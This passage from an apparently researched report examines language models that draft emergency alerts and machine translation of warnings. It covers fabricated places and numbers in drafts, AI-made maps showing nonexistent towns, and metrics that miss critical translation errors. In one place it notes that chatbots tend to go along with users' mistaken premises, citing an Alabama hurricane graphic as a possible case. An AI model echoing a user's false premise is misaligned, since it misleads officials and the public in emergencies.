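| Fine-tuning with context | As above, plus FEMA's advice and the earlier warnings about the event | 0.453 |

ORPO adds a term to the quantity that training tries to reduce:

loss = fine-tuning loss + λ × odds-ratio loss

The second part grows when the model assigns the flawed warning nearly as much probability as the good one, or more, and λ sets its weight. The extra effort helped very little. A larger Llama model acting as judge chose ORPO's drafts over those from plain fine-tuning between 49% and 55% of the time. Most of the gain in the last row came from the earlier warnings, which helped the model keep a consistent style as an event unfolded.

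The flawed warnings were more useful for training an automatic editor, which raised the ROUGE-1 score of warnings with both faults from 0.266 to 0.380. The editor could improve the tone and the advice, but it could not detect a wrong town because it was given the flawed text without the list of events. The researchers also did not ask for wrong places, times or numbers when they generated the flawed set.

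ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference text, also fails to distinguish serious errors from harmless differences in wording. In a 40-word warning, one wrong county lowers the score by a fortieth, about as much as a harmless synonym does. The researchers acknowledge that they did little analysis of factual accuracy, and they want such models used only to assist experts.

#### Emergencies outside the training data

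A county may have to warn of a type of emergency that the model was not trained on. To simulate this, Gonella and colleagues trained models on two types of emergency and tested them on a third, using attacks, tornadoes and winter weather but not the other ten types. They tested one version with FEMA's advice for each emergency in its prompts and one without.

Both versions described the unfamiliar threat about equally well, with a ROUGE-1 score of 0.51. The advice to the public was much further from the reference, at 0.25 without FEMA's text and 0.27 with it. The difference between the versions was larger in the judge model's comparisons. It chose the drafts written with FEMA's text in 74% of the comparisons for attacks, 71% for winter weather and 63% for tornadoes.

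Llama had probably been trained on a good deal of tornado advice before the experiment. The researchers checked this with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 7 means that predicting each token is about as hard as choosing among seven equally likely ones. Tornado advice scored 6.7, attack advice 8.3 and winter weather advice 9.1. For an unusual emergency, then, the official should paste in the wording for the protective action rather than have the model write it.

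Including FEMA advice in a model's prompt does not always produce warnings that experts prefer. In *CrisiLangs*, Gonella, Menini and Guerini (2026) trained one model to write warnings in English, Italian, German, Greek and Bulgarian, using examples of every type. For each language, one native speaker with expertise in crisis communication compared three drafts for each of 50 events. In all five languages, the raters preferred the drafts written at the lowest temperature, 0.2, most often. Four of the five raters preferred the model without FEMA advice in its prompt.

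The Bulgarian rater rejected all three drafts for 13 of the 50 events in the version with FEMA's advice, compared with none in the version without it. The automatic scores did not reflect this difference. At the lowest temperature, the two Bulgarian versions scored 0.283 and 0.281 on a related overlap measure. The researchers suggest that a long block of instructions can distract a model from the details of the event when it has already learned what the instructions say. A single rater per language is thin evidence, but 13 unusable events out of 50 is hard to explain by one rater's taste.

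### What the drafts got wrong

The overlap scores don't show the kinds of mistake that would matter to a reader. These mistakes are easier to see in the drafts that Gonella and colleagues printed alongside the notes each model received.

| Error | The notes | The draft | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented place | Extreme heat in six named counties of Nebraska and Iowa | A headline about Omaha and Council Bluffs, which lie in none of them | Zero-shot with guidelines |
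| Wrong place | The latest event is flooding on the Pearl River near Columbia | A warning about the river at Rockport | Zero-shot with guidelines |
| Changed number | Gusts "up to 85 mph" | "gusts over 85 mph" | Few-shot |
| Dropped fact | The same six counties | "in your area" | Fine-tuned with context |
| Raised urgency | Winds of 74 to 110 mph "may occur" | The danger of such winds "persists" | Zero-shot |
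| Lowered urgency | A bomb attack on a tax office in France | "An incident has taken place" | Fine-tuned with context |

The researchers chose these examples to illustrate problems, so they don't show how common each error is. Llama 3.1 8B dates from 2024 and is far weaker than the models behind today's chatbots, which should make fewer such mistakes.

The additions are dangerous because they are believable. One draft about the French bombing put the tax office on the Cours Mirabeau, a famous street in the right city, but the notes had named no street. The hurricane draft that changed the gusts also said the storm surge would last "through Thursday", though the notes never mentioned Thursday. Another told people to go to "pre-arranged shelter locations" when the list of events included none.

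The fine-tuned model's two omissions, by contrast, came from its training. GPT-4o-mini was prompted to leave the type of weapon out of the training data to avoid panic, so the fine-tuned model called a bomb attack an "incident". By Sutton's checklist, that warning fails to state the hazard. It also leaves out the six counties, as does the reference warning, so the model reproduced a fault that its training rewarded. "In your area" can mislead even in a phone alert targeted at the affected area, because signals spill over the edge and reach some people outside it.

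Some drafts were also too long. When the untrained model received style rules and FEMA's advice, its drafts averaged 391 characters, although the prompt set a limit of 300 and phones accept at most 360. The longest had 610. One hurricane draft breaks off at "stay away from w", probably because the software stopped generating text at a preset limit. The fine-tuned model with context never exceeded 335 characters.

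All these models received correct notes. If an official asks for an alert directing evacuees over a bridge that closed an hour ago, a model with no other information will write a clear, well-organised alert that sends people to the bridge. Chatbots also tend to go along with their users' requests, so they can make a mistaken premise look more authoritative.

### A storm graphic in Alabama and a map of Idaho

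The AI graphic for Hurricane Isaias may be an example of such agreement. On 8 October 2026, *Alabama emergency manager urges residents not to use social media for updates* (Duggins, 2026) reported that forecasters expected landfall late on Friday or early on Saturday, anywhere from Ocean Springs, Mississippi, to the western Florida panhandle. Isaias came ashore as a Category 3 hurricane.

The county emergency manager published his inaccurate "sting jet" graphic, and Myers told Grist that the chatbot "did what he wanted it to do". Meteorologists mostly use "sting jet" for a narrow band of descending wind in certain storms outside the tropics. The article names neither the county nor the chatbot. It also doesn't make clear whether the manager or the chatbot introduced the term, so the fault could have been in the request, the drawing or both.

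The evidence about Idaho is firmer, because the National Weather Service confirmed what happened. Mellen reported in *'Whata Bod'* (The Washington Post, January 2026) that the agency's office in Missoula had posted a wind forecast for Camas Prairie, Idaho, on a map with several towns that don't exist. According to the forecast, "Orangeotild" had a 10% chance of high winds and "Whata Bod" would escape the stronger gusts. The Weather Service said that a local office had used AI to create the base map, and that the map showed "illegible city names". Staff deleted the post two days after the forecast, on the day the newspaper asked about it.

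This was a mild forecast, not a warning, and nothing in the agency's statement suggests that the wind figures were wrong. But someone in a real town on Camas Prairie could not have found that town on the map. An image generator draws a place name as a shape that resembles lettering, while ordinary mapping software takes names and coordinates from a database. An office that wants an attractive graphic can use AI to design the frame and mapping software to place the towns.

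Mellen also describes a November 2025 forecast from the Rapid City office in South Dakota that had misspelled place names and the logo of Google's Gemini. The Weather Service did not confirm that AI had made it. It is even less certain that AI made a map of suspected arsons that DeKalb County in Georgia gave the press. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Is it AI?* (2026), the map had roads in the wrong places and garbled letters in a street name. The interim fire chief apologised but thought someone had taken the image from Google. Two experts said that the mistakes resembled those of generative AI but that they could not be sure. When one of them, Pascal Van Hentenryck of Georgia Tech, asked Microsoft's Copilot to map the same fires, it made similar errors in a map that he found very convincing.

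### The case for drafting aids

Judging these tools fairly means comparing their drafts with the warnings officials send now, which Sutton's ten-year review found to be usually incomplete. Sutton also told Congress that many agencies still send only the 90-character version. Research has found that messages this short delay people's response because they leave out so much.

Unclear wording may have contributed to deaths. After a wildfire in 2017, heavy rain threatened Montecito, California, with mudslides. Grist reports that Santa Barbara County told everyone in the "voluntary evacuation zone" to stay alert and be ready to leave immediately. Most of them should already have been leaving, but many took the notice as optional, and others did not want to evacuate twice in a month. The mudslide killed 23 people. A drafting model could have replaced the confusing label but could not have detected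 that the county should be ordering people to leave. A clearer text telling people to get ready might have saved few lives.

Rob Dale, the Michigan emergency manager, argues that an official who last sent an alert 15 years ago, and who now has a chemical plume approaching and the phone ringing, will probably write a worse one than an AI would. He would let a chatbot draft the alert but would keep control of sending it. Snair and colleagues also claim that AI tools make messages clearer and improve efficiency, though Snair founded a company that sells such tools.

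Direct comparisons between AI and human drafts are scarce. Texas Connect's *AI to the rescue?* (2025), a University of Texas magazine article, describes one from February 2025, in which researchers ran Facebook adverts about preparing for emergencies, some written by people and some by AI. The AI adverts caused more concern, while the human ones made people feel safer, and viewers often found the AI text more credible. Concern can be useful if it gets people to prepare, but if readers find AI text more credible, they will also believe its mistakes more readily. The adverts were not alerts about a danger already under way, and the article gives no sample size.

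A simpler aid, which needs no language model, has better evidence behind it. The software prompts the official for each item and supplies expert-reviewed wording from the lexicon. *The Complete Message is the Best Message* (Sutton, Olson and colleagues, 2025) compared alerts that used the lexicon's wording and order with alerts in the style agencies use now. According to Sutton's slides for EENA, the study had 973 participants, all from New York City. People who read the standardised alerts understood and believed them more, and felt more able to act, even when the ordinary alert was also complete. Sutton helped to write the lexicon, so an independent replication would be welcome.

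Sutton and her team built such a tool, the Message Design Dashboard, with FEMA funding and trained more than 500 emergency managers before the contract ended in May 2025. She has asked Congress to consider requiring similar prompts in all commercial alerting software. EM1 and ChatGPT should therefore be compared with a good form as well as with a bad alert. Unlike a form, a model can turn scribbled notes into sentences or handle a hazard that isn't on the list. But if an official doesn't know the evacuation area, a form shows an empty box, while a chatbot may leave a blank, as EM1's model did, or make up a location, such as Omaha.

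## How machine translation changes the meaning of a warning

Many warnings have to go out in more than one language. Translation can introduce a factual error into a correct draft, and the official who approved the English often can't read the translation. A translation error is critical if it changes what the reader would believe about the danger or do about it. Turning "leave by the north road" into "leave by the south road" is critical, while a clumsy phrase or a wrong gender ending usually isn't.

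### How a machine translates a sentence

Modern translation services use neural networks. A dedicated translation system learns from millions of sentence pairs, each an original with its translation, and typically has two parts. The encoder converts the original into lists of numbers that represent each word in its context. The decoder then writes the translation one token at a time, using those numbers and the tokens it has already written:

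probability of the translation = P(token 1 | original) × P(token 2 | original, token 1) × …

The software looks for a translation that makes this product high.

A large language model translates a warning the same way it drafts one, by continuing the text in its prompt, which contains the original. It usually has no separate encoder. It has learned mostly from ordinary text, with far fewer translated pairs. Its advantage is that an official can add instructions, such as a list of approved terms.

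In both kinds of system, the probability of a word depends partly on what usually comes next in the target language. Mistakes therefore tend to read smoothly, and a reader who can't see the original has little reason to suspect them.

### Why warnings are hard to translate

Much of the text used to train these systems, such as news articles and parliamentary speeches, consists of full sentences in context, but warnings are clipped. San Juan County's flood alert began "Breeched banks", a misspelled fragment that doesn't mention a river. English adds to the difficulty because its imperatives have no distinct verb form. "Open shelters" can be an order to open shelters or a description of shelters that are already open.

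Three studies give examples of actual machine translation errors, though none comes from a live warning. *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (Ticona and Anastasopoulos, 2026) includes emergency sentences translated by a small version of NLLB-200, Meta's open system for more than 200 languages. *Translating Under Pressure* (Castaldo, Staiano and colleagues, 2026) shows errors in translations from Italian by a further-trained version of Tower-Plus, a small model. *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (Bansal, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of commercial services.

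| Problem | Original | Machine translation | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order becomes description | "open community shelters" | Spanish for "opening community shelters" | NLLB-200 |
| Wrong hazard | "A major gas leak" | Chinese that reads as "an atmosphere leak" | NLLB-200 |
| Vaguer hazard | "A tornado has touched down" | Marathi for "a storm has struck" | NLLB-200 |
| Wrong action | "securing loose objects" | Chinese for "installing loose objects" | NLLB-200 |
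| Missing sentence | A forecast of strong winds, then a request for help tying things down | Marathi with the forecast only | NLLB-200 |
| Wrong name | The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development | "the United Nations" | Tower-Plus |
| Lost severity | The "disastrous" impact of floods | "the impact of floods" | Tower-Plus, trained to simplify |
| Wrong language | Sentences to be translated into Kurmanji Kurdish | Sorani Kurdish | GPT-5.4 and Gemini |

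Ticona and Anastasopoulos chose the sentences behind the first five rows to show how a model's urgency ratings varied, and did not mark the translation errors. The rows therefore show what kinds of error occur but not how often.

Machine translation can wrongly translate place names that are also ordinary words. One of the evacuation areas in San Juan County was called Railroad. If the Spanish version turned that name into "ferrocarril", readers would see an instruction to leave the railway.

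Numbers and times can be mistranslated even when the digits are right. Amharic speakers in Ethiopia commonly count the hours from dawn and dusk, so 7 pm is one o'clock at night. If a machine keeps the 7 when it translates "leave by 7 pm", a reader may take it to mean 1 am, which is six hours too late.

Negation often depends on one short word. If a translation drops the "not" from "Do not drive through floodwater", the warning becomes an instruction to drive through it.

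Terms that grade danger are hard to translate because their order is a convention that isn't clear from the words themselves. In American weather alerts, a "watch" means that conditions favour a dangerous event, and a "warning" means that the event is happening or about to happen. The Spanish words "aviso", "alerta" and "advertencia" can all translate "warning", and "aviso" can also mean an ordinary notice. If a system translates "warning" as "aviso" in the morning and "alerta" in the afternoon, readers can't tell whether the danger has grown. An agency can set one translation for each term, but it then has to teach the public what the grades mean.

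### What BLEU and chrF measure

Researchers usually score a machine translation by comparing it with a human one. The two most common scores are BLEU and chrF. *Introducing the National Weather Service Artificial Intelligence Language Translation Program*, by Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues, gives the formulas for both among the measures for the US weather service's translations.

BLEU counts runs of one, two, three and four consecutive words. For each length n, p_n is the share of the machine's runs that also appear in the human version. Then

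BLEU = brevity penalty × (p_1 × p_2 × p_3 × p_4)^(1/4)

The brevity penalty is 1 unless the machine's version is shorter than the human one. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100.

chrF does the same kind of counting with runs of one to six characters. P is the average share of the machine's runs that appear in the human version, and R is the average share of the human version's runs that appear in the machine's. With the usual weighting, which makes R count for more,

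chrF = 5 × P × R / (4 × P + R)

A variant, chrF++, also counts single words and pairs of words. Counting characters penalizes translations less in languages where words take many endings, because a word with one wrong ending still gets most of the credit.

Suppose that the human translation, shown here in English so that the errors are visible, is "Leave your home now and go to the school on North Street". One machine translation is identical except that it has "South Street". It matches the human version in 11 of 12 words, 9 of 11 pairs of consecutive words, 8 of 10 runs of three and 7 of 9 runs of four.

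BLEU = (11/12 × 9/11 × 8/10 × 7/9)^(1/4) = 0.83

A second machine produces "You must leave home now and go to the North Street school", which is correct. Its matches are 10 of 12 single words, 6 of 11 two-word sequences, 4 of 10 three-word sequences and 3 of 9 four-word sequences.

| Machine translation | BLEU | chrF | Where readers go |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Leave your home now and go to the school on South Street" | 83 | 87 | The wrong street |
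| "You must leave home now and go to the North Street school" | 50 | 70 | The right school |

The dangerous translation scores higher on both metrics. Like ROUGE, these metrics ignore how much a changed word matters, and they fall further when a change breaks up more matching runs of text.

Averaging over a test set hides the error further. In 2,000 sentences of this length, one wrong street is one word in 24,000, too small an error to show in any published score. Bansal and colleagues interpret BLEU using a rule of thumb from Google, in which scores of 30 to 40 mean understandable to good translations and scores above 60 mean translations that are often better than human. These bands apply to whole test sets, but even a set full of sentences like the South Street one would score above 60.

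A newer measure, COMET, is a neural network trained to predict human ratings of translations. It can recognise a good paraphrase, but Bansal and colleagues found that it doesn't adequately support many of the smaller languages in their study.

### Ten facts in five languages

A more useful measure for warnings is the share of messages in which every essential fact is right. Suppose that a warning has ten such facts, including the town, the road to take and the time to leave, and that a machine translates each correctly 99% of the time. If the errors are independent,

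chance that all ten are right = 0.99^10 = 0.90

About one message in ten then has at least one wrong fact. If the same warning goes out in five languages, it has fifty chances to go wrong:

chance that all fifty are right = 0.99^50 = 0.61

In nearly two warnings out of five, at least one language group would receive a wrong fact. To get all fifty facts right in 99% of warnings, the machine would need to translate each fact correctly about 99.98% of the time.

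Real errors are not fully independent. An ambiguous English phrase may cause the same mistake in all five languages, which concentrates the errors in fewer warnings. If the five versions always failed together, 90% of warnings would again have no error. The true figure for a machine this accurate is probably between 61% and 90%. The 99% is an assumption, because none of the studies discussed here measured accuracy fact by fact.

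### Smaller languages

The largest comparisons use *TICO-19* (2020), a set of sentences about the COVID-19 pandemic that people translated into more than 30 languages. More than half of its roughly 2,100 test sentences come from Wikipedia, about a third come from medical papers, and only 99 are announcements.

Bansal and colleagues translated these sentences between English and 36 languages, most recently in May and June 2026. They counted a translation service as usable for a language if it scored at least 30 on BLEU and 45 on chrF++. These are Google Translate's BLEU scores for six of the languages:

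| Language | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Latin American Spanish | 56.0 | 53.2 |
| Arabic | 33.2 | 45.4 |
| Nepali | 23.5 | 54.6 |
| Somali | 18.2 | 39.7 |
| Amharic | 12.5 | 38.2 |
| Dinka | 4.5 | 14.3 |

A warning written in English has to be translated out of English, and machine translation is weaker in that direction than into English. Some of the gap in BLEU scores comes from how BLEU counts words, because Amharic puts into one word what English spreads over several, and one wrong ending loses the whole word. But Amharic also has a large gap on chrF++, scoring 36 from English and 61 into English. Of the 19 languages that aid organisations had marked as priorities, only Khmer and Lingala had a usable service from English.

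The main reason is a shortage of translated text to learn from. A language model trained on little text in one language may switch to a related language for which it had more. That may explain why GPT-5.4 and Gemini answered requests for Kurmanji in Sorani. Both are forms of Kurdish, but Kurmanji mostly uses the Latin alphabet and Sorani an Arabic one, so many Kurmanji readers could not read the result.

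Google usually scored highest, and the language models were rarely competitive in the priority languages. Bansal and colleagues tested only small, cheap versions of Gemini and Claude, so a larger or newer model might do better. They also suspect that some systems trained on TICO-19, which has been public since 2020, and this would inflate those systems' scores. They checked their thresholds against human judgement for only a few languages, and only for translation into English, so it remains untested whether a score of 30 means "usable" for a warning in Somali.

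Scores can also change without the agency doing anything. The chrF++ score for Google's translations from Somali fell from 58 in 2023 to 37 in 2025, then recovered to 59 in 2026. The score for Microsoft's translations into Pashto fell from 47 to 38 and has barely recovered. An agency that tests a service only once, before buying it, would miss such a drop. According to Bansal and colleagues, some emergency managers have judged a tool's quality in all languages by its output in the one language a colleague happened to speak.

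#### What "supported" can leave out

A service may support a language only in a form that people don't use. *LLMs in the Real World* (Court, Downing and Elsner, 2026) reports a visit to an American emergency call centre whose text service advertised machine translation in 55 languages. The list omitted some of the languages most common in the county. A native Arabic speaker and a native Nepali speaker tried the service, and both had trouble. The system expected Modern Standard Arabic, but people text in their own dialects. It recognised Nepali only in the Devanagari script, while most local Nepali speakers text in Latin letters, and the tester wasn't sure how to use a Devanagari keyboard.

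These were incoming messages, so the result doesn't apply directly to public warnings. Many Arabic speakers who never text in the standard language can still read it. But the call centre's staff had received no evaluation data from their supplier, and an agency that buys a translator for its warnings might not receive any either.

### Does urgency survive translation?

A translated warning may sound less urgent than the original even if every fact is right. Ticona and Anastasopoulos tried to measure this in two steps.

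The first test compared four open models on TICO-19 in 30 languages, using spBLEU, a version of BLEU that counts pieces of words. Translating from English, NLLB-200 averaged 32.4, Aya-101 22.4, X-ALMA 16.6 and the smallest Llama 3.2 model 7.4. Translating into English, NLLB-200 averaged 41.4.

The averages are more believable than the scores for single languages. In the paper, NLLB-200 scores 5.6 into Latin American Spanish, one of the easiest languages for machines, and 45.0 into Nigerian Fulfulde, for which no commercial service in Bansal and colleagues' study reached 5 on ordinary BLEU. In four rows, two different measures have exactly the same value. Someone may have attached scores to the wrong languages or copied them into the wrong column. Swapped languages would leave the averages unchanged, but the table is not a reliable basis for choosing a translator for a particular language.

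To study urgency in the second step, the researchers had ChatGPT write short disaster scenarios, picked 100, and translated them into 29 languages with the small NLLB-200 model. The small Llama model then rated each version on a six-point scale from "Not Urgent" to "Critical". It rated a gas leak Critical in English and Indonesian, High in Spanish, Medium in Chinese, Low in Marathi and Not Urgent in Amharic. In another example, which Ticona and Anastasopoulos present in the conference version, residents of a flood zone must evacuate immediately. People rated this warning High in all four languages tested, while Llama's ratings ranged from Critical in Spanish to Not Urgent in Hindi.

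This is good evidence against letting such a model sort emergency messages by urgency, but much weaker evidence that translation removes urgency. The model has only a billion parameters, officially supports eight languages, and received its instructions in translation too. It gave a valid rating for at least 80% of the scenarios in only 14 of the 30 languages. When it rates a gas leak described in Amharic as "Not Urgent", the translation may be at fault, but the model may also handle Amharic poorly.

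Human readers would be a better test, and the study had eight, two native speakers each of Spanish, Greek, Bengali and Hindi. Each rated half of the scenarios in English and the other half in their own language. Ticona and Anastasopoulos conclude that people's ratings stayed consistent across languages, but their figures don't clearly show this. In the grid that appears to hold the human ratings, no scenario rated Critical in English kept that rating in translation, and 29% became Not Urgent. Because different people rated the English and translated versions of each scenario, a difference in rating could come from the person or the wording. The researchers call the work a first approach, with invented scenarios and raters who were graduate students, not emergency staff. They did not measure whether people reading the translation would leave home later.

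### Italian emergency texts

Better evidence on wording requires real emergency texts and people to mark the translation errors. *ITALERT* (Staiano, Han and colleagues, 2025) provides both for Italian, with texts totalling 6,622 words in Italian and 6,596 in English. They cover floods, earthquakes, forest fires, volcanic eruptions, tsunamis, industrial accidents, nuclear risks and dam failures. GPT-4o and Google Translate translated each segment, and three people marked whether each translation had an error and of what kind.

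Staiano and Chiusaroli report that both systems had trouble with ambiguous context, specialist terms and register (the level of formality and authority a text conveys). Italian and English are both large, well-supported languages, so scarce data alone does not explain these weaknesses. But most systems translate more easily into English than out of it, and the annotators judged the wording, not how readers would act on it.

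Judging the wording is difficult. In *Towards a reliable annotation framework for crisis MT evaluation*, a follow-up on how far the annotators agreed, Staiano, Monti and Chiusaroli (2025) conclude that annotators need training in the subject and well-defined rules. An error rate for translated warnings therefore depends partly on who counts the errors.

### Training a model on crisis text

Castaldo and colleagues used the Italian collection to build a specialised translator that would produce simple English for visitors and residents with limited Italian. Starting from 498 cleaned segments, they searched millions of general Italian–English sentence pairs for similar ones and fine-tuned Tower-Plus on the roughly 36,000 they kept. They then trained it to prefer simplified translations, which another model had written for level A2, the second-lowest of six levels on the European scale for language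 learners.

| Version | BLEU | COMET | Reading ease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 41 | 0.88 | 29 |
| Crisis text only | 39 | 0.87 | 32 |
| Simplification only | 7 | 0.73 | 74 |
| Crisis text, then simplification | 21 | 0.82 | 46 |

Reading ease is the Flesch score, which is based on the length of words and sentences. Higher is easier.

Training on crisis text slightly lowered all the translation scores. But as the last row shows, the model trained on crisis text lost much less accuracy when it was later trained to simplify. BLEU exaggerates the loss because it penalizes simpler words that differ from the human translation even when they're right, so COMET is the fairer measure here.

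The final version is also not very simple. By another standard readability formula, a reader would need more than twelve years of American schooling to understand its English, which is far above level A2.

Two translators then checked 250 segments from each trained version. The crisis-text version averaged 95 points out of 100 and had 56 errors. The simplified version averaged 83 and had 213 errors, of which the translators called 161 minor. Most of its errors were omissions or words less specific than the original. For example, one translation no longer described the impact of the floods as "disastrous". Simplifying a warning may remove details that readers need, such as the name of a road given in a subordinate clause.

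It is unclear how far these results apply to warnings, because many of the sentences in the evaluation aren't warnings. Printed examples include one about poverty among disabled women and another about "internet pollution". The researchers did not test whether readers could act on the translations, but propose asking people what they would do after reading them.

### Software that looks for critical errors

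If average scores miss the errors that matter, a second system could look for those errors directly. Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2026), in *Towards Reliable Machine Translation*, gave language models an English sentence with its German translation and asked for one of two answers, error or no error. Their more detailed instructions listed five kinds of critical error:

- abusive language added or removed
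- a health or safety risk added or removed
- a wrong or missing name
- reversed negation or feeling, such as "don't" becoming "do"
- a wrong number, date, time or unit.

This list applies well to warnings. The researchers measured success with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect sorting and 0 for sorting no better than chance. They tested GPT-4o-mini both without further training and after training on about 170,000 labelled pairs.

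| Test set | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| WMT-21 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| WMT-22 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| SynCED-EnDe 2025, partly artificial errors | 0.92 | 0.94 |

The low scores on WMT-21 matter most because its errors are subtler changes of meaning. The trained model's F1 score for finding errors there was 0.65. F1 combines the share of errors the model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. If the two shares are equal, the model misses about a third of the critical errors, and about a third of its alarms are false.

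All three sets are English to German, and none consists of emergency warnings. Nobody is likely to have 170,000 labelled pairs for the languages where machine translation is worst, so the scores before training are a better guide to what an agency could expect. Even those scores may be too high for Somali or Amharic, which the models handle less well than German.

Another approach is to have a second system translate the text back into English and compare it with the original. The US weather service does this, according to Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues. The comparison can expose a dropped sentence or a lost "not". But it would miss some critical errors, because "ferrocarril" comes back as "railroad", and seven o'clock in Amharic may come back as seven o'clock.

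Chopra and colleagues also instruct the model to answer "no error" when it is uncertain. That suits a benchmark in which most translations are fine. For warnings, the rule for earthquake alerts, which weighs false alarms against missed events, favors flagging a possible error. A false alarm from the checker takes a few minutes of a translator's time, if the agency has a translator to call, while a missed error can send people to South Street.

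## AI translation in service and the fixed-template alternative

The US National Weather Service publishes machine translations of some urgent warnings without anyone reading them first. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone alerts, has rejected machine translation for those alerts and chosen templates that people translate in advance.

The Weather Service turned to AI because translating by hand was too slow. Bilingual forecasters translated on top of their regular duties, and a hurricane advisory took them 45 minutes to an hour, longer than many tornado warnings last. Human translation could fail too. In 1987 a tornado killed or injured 151 of the 183 residents of Saragosa, Texas, many of whom spoke only Spanish. The town's one Spanish-language radio station had carried the warning. According to the University of Illinois' *Researchers advance first-of-its-kind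 AI tool for translating life-saving weather warnings*, the message failed because it was a literal translation and "warning" has no Spanish equivalent.

### How forecasters and Lilt trained the system

*From Binary to Bilingual* (Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the programme. The Weather Service started it in 2021 and first tried a Google translation model. It then chose Lilt, a translation company in California, and ran a nine-month pilot with its office in San Juan, Puerto Rico, which has worked in English and Spanish since the 1960s. The first training texts were hurricane bulletins from 2017 to 2020 with their Spanish translations.

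During the pilot, each new bulletin also trained the model:

1. The Weather Service's software sent the English text to Lilt, whose model drafted a Spanish version.
2. A forecaster corrected the draft. After each correction, the model revised its suggestion for the rest of the sentence.
3. A second reviewer marked each finished sentence as reviewed, and the system stored it.
4. When an identical English sentence appeared in a later bulletin, the system inserted the stored translation instead of generating a new one.

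Forecasters had an hour to review and edit each translation before the system released it automatically.

Reusing stored sentences is a fixed rule, and it works well because the same sentences recur in weather bulletins. A stored sentence is much like a template, but it comes from something someone has already translated, so nobody has to foresee the need for it.

The pilot also exposed problems in the human translations. San Juan's forecasters had always written "tronada" for a thunderstorm, but Cuban and Mexican colleagues didn't recognise the word, so the national Spanish model uses "tormenta eléctrica" or "tormenta". Lilt's linguists removed more than 9,000 inconsistent or outdated usages from about 44,000 sentences. They also added about 200 artificial sentences in which the day, temperature or wind speed varied, so that the model would learn common forecast phrases.

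Training for each additional language starts with 60,000 to 80,000 words of weather text. According to MeriTalk's *NWS Scales Back AI Weather Translations Amid Funding, Planning Gaps*, initial training takes about three months. After that, translators and bilingual meteorologists keep the model up to date by correcting texts in certain months each year, covering different seasons, regions and hazards.

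### What the programme covers

The system translates forecasts, watches, warnings and hurricane bulletins into Spanish, Simplified Chinese, Vietnamese, French and Samoan. The National Hurricane Center has officially issued AI-translated Spanish advisories since the 2025 season. Local offices also use the system for safety graphics and social media posts.

*Weather Safety* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that only about a quarter of local forecast offices were taking part in December 2025. MeriTalk gives the number as 36. A 2026 poster by Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues gives 31 offices and up to 12 languages. GAO lists five languages, which is the safer figure because the programme team's own longer paper lists the same five.

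The Weather Service has ten priority languages, chosen for how many of their speakers have limited English. Five languages are in service. Four of these are national priorities, and the fifth, Samoan, is for the office in American Samoa. The six priority languages not in service are Arabic, Haitian Creole, Korean, Portuguese, Russian and Somali.

The AI translations don't go out as phone alerts or over the Emergency Alert System. The Weather Service sends all its phone alerts in both English and Spanish, but it writes the Spanish ones from templates. The phone network can't carry some of the characters in an ordinary Spanish translation, according to Nextgov's *National Weather Service’s AI translation project lacks long-term plan, watchdog says* (2026).

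The Weather Service puts its translations on a separate site, behind several drop-down menus, rather than on its main website or local forecast pages. A Vietnamese speaker therefore has to go looking for a translated tornado warning.

### Who checks a translation, and when

In the San Juan pilot, a forecaster worked on the text before release. Urgent warnings can now go through Instant Translate instead, which combines stored sentences with new machine translation, takes about a minute and has no human review. According to Smart Cities Dive (2026), officials in two regional offices told GAO that AI was the only way to translate effectively in real time.

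A model without the weather training afterwards translates the text back into English as a check. Staff can see the resulting scores on a dashboard and investigate the low ones. Readers can also click a thumbs-down icon, which sends the translation to a human reviewer. Clicking it doesn't record a reason, and someone who reads only Vietnamese can't know that the translation omits a road or a county.

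A translation can get a low back-translation score even when it matches a human translator's exactly, so someone who reads the language still has to check it. Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues give the example of "Tropical Weather Outlook". The Spanish machine translation was identical to the human one, but translated back into English it became "Perspective on Weather Conditions in the Tropics". That scored 6.6 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures matching word sequences, and the researchers count anything below 15 as bad. The French machine translation differed from the human one, yet it scored better than the Spanish on four of the five measures. The researchers caution that some of these measures work badly on such short phrases, and they didn't intend the example as a test of the model.

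Each translated product carries a notice that it may contain omissions and errors and that "the English text is always the authorized version". This is honest, but it is little help to a reader who can't read the English.

### What the "95% accuracy" measures

Trujillo-Falcón, a professor at the University of Illinois, told the university's news service that the system translates some products in 5 to 7 minutes instead of up to an hour, with accuracy scores above 95%. Both figures match the results from the San Juan pilot.

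| | Tropical outlook | Hurricane advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Time by hand | 10–30 minutes | 45–60 minutes |
| Time with Lilt, 2022 | 2–5 minutes | 10–15 minutes |
| Time with Lilt, 2023 | 2–3 minutes | 5–7 minutes |
| Score before weather training (estimated) | 65% | 65% |
| Score in 2022 | 95% | 95% |
| Score in 2023 | 99% | 99% |

The times are for a bilingual forecaster working with the software, so they include human correction. They are good evidence that the system saves skilled people a lot of work.

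The scores are much weaker evidence of accuracy. Lilt's measure, Word Prediction Accuracy, compares the words the model predicts with the words in the human editor's version, so a high score means the editor changed little. The score also goes up if a tired forecaster accepts a wrong suggestion. Like BLEU, the measure ignores how much each word matters.

The scores also come from Spanish hurricane bulletins that forecasters edited, and Lilt doesn't calculate them for Instant Translate. The "above 95%" figure therefore doesn't apply to an unreviewed tornado warning in Vietnamese or Samoan. The Weather Service built its back-translation dashboard partly to fill this gap, but Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues publish no overall results from it.

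The study also comes from people with a stake in the programme, including Weather Service staff who run it and an employee of Lilt. To their credit, they are frank about the missing score for automatic translations, but an independent test would be worth more. In such a test, bilingual readers could check every place, time and instruction in several hundred automatically translated warnings in each language.

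Grist reports that Google Translate has turned "tornado watch" into the Spanish for "tornado clock", and has used the word for "hairbrush" when translating "brush fires". A specialised model trained on weather text, with a fixed list of approved terms, should avoid such errors.

### Four weeks without translations

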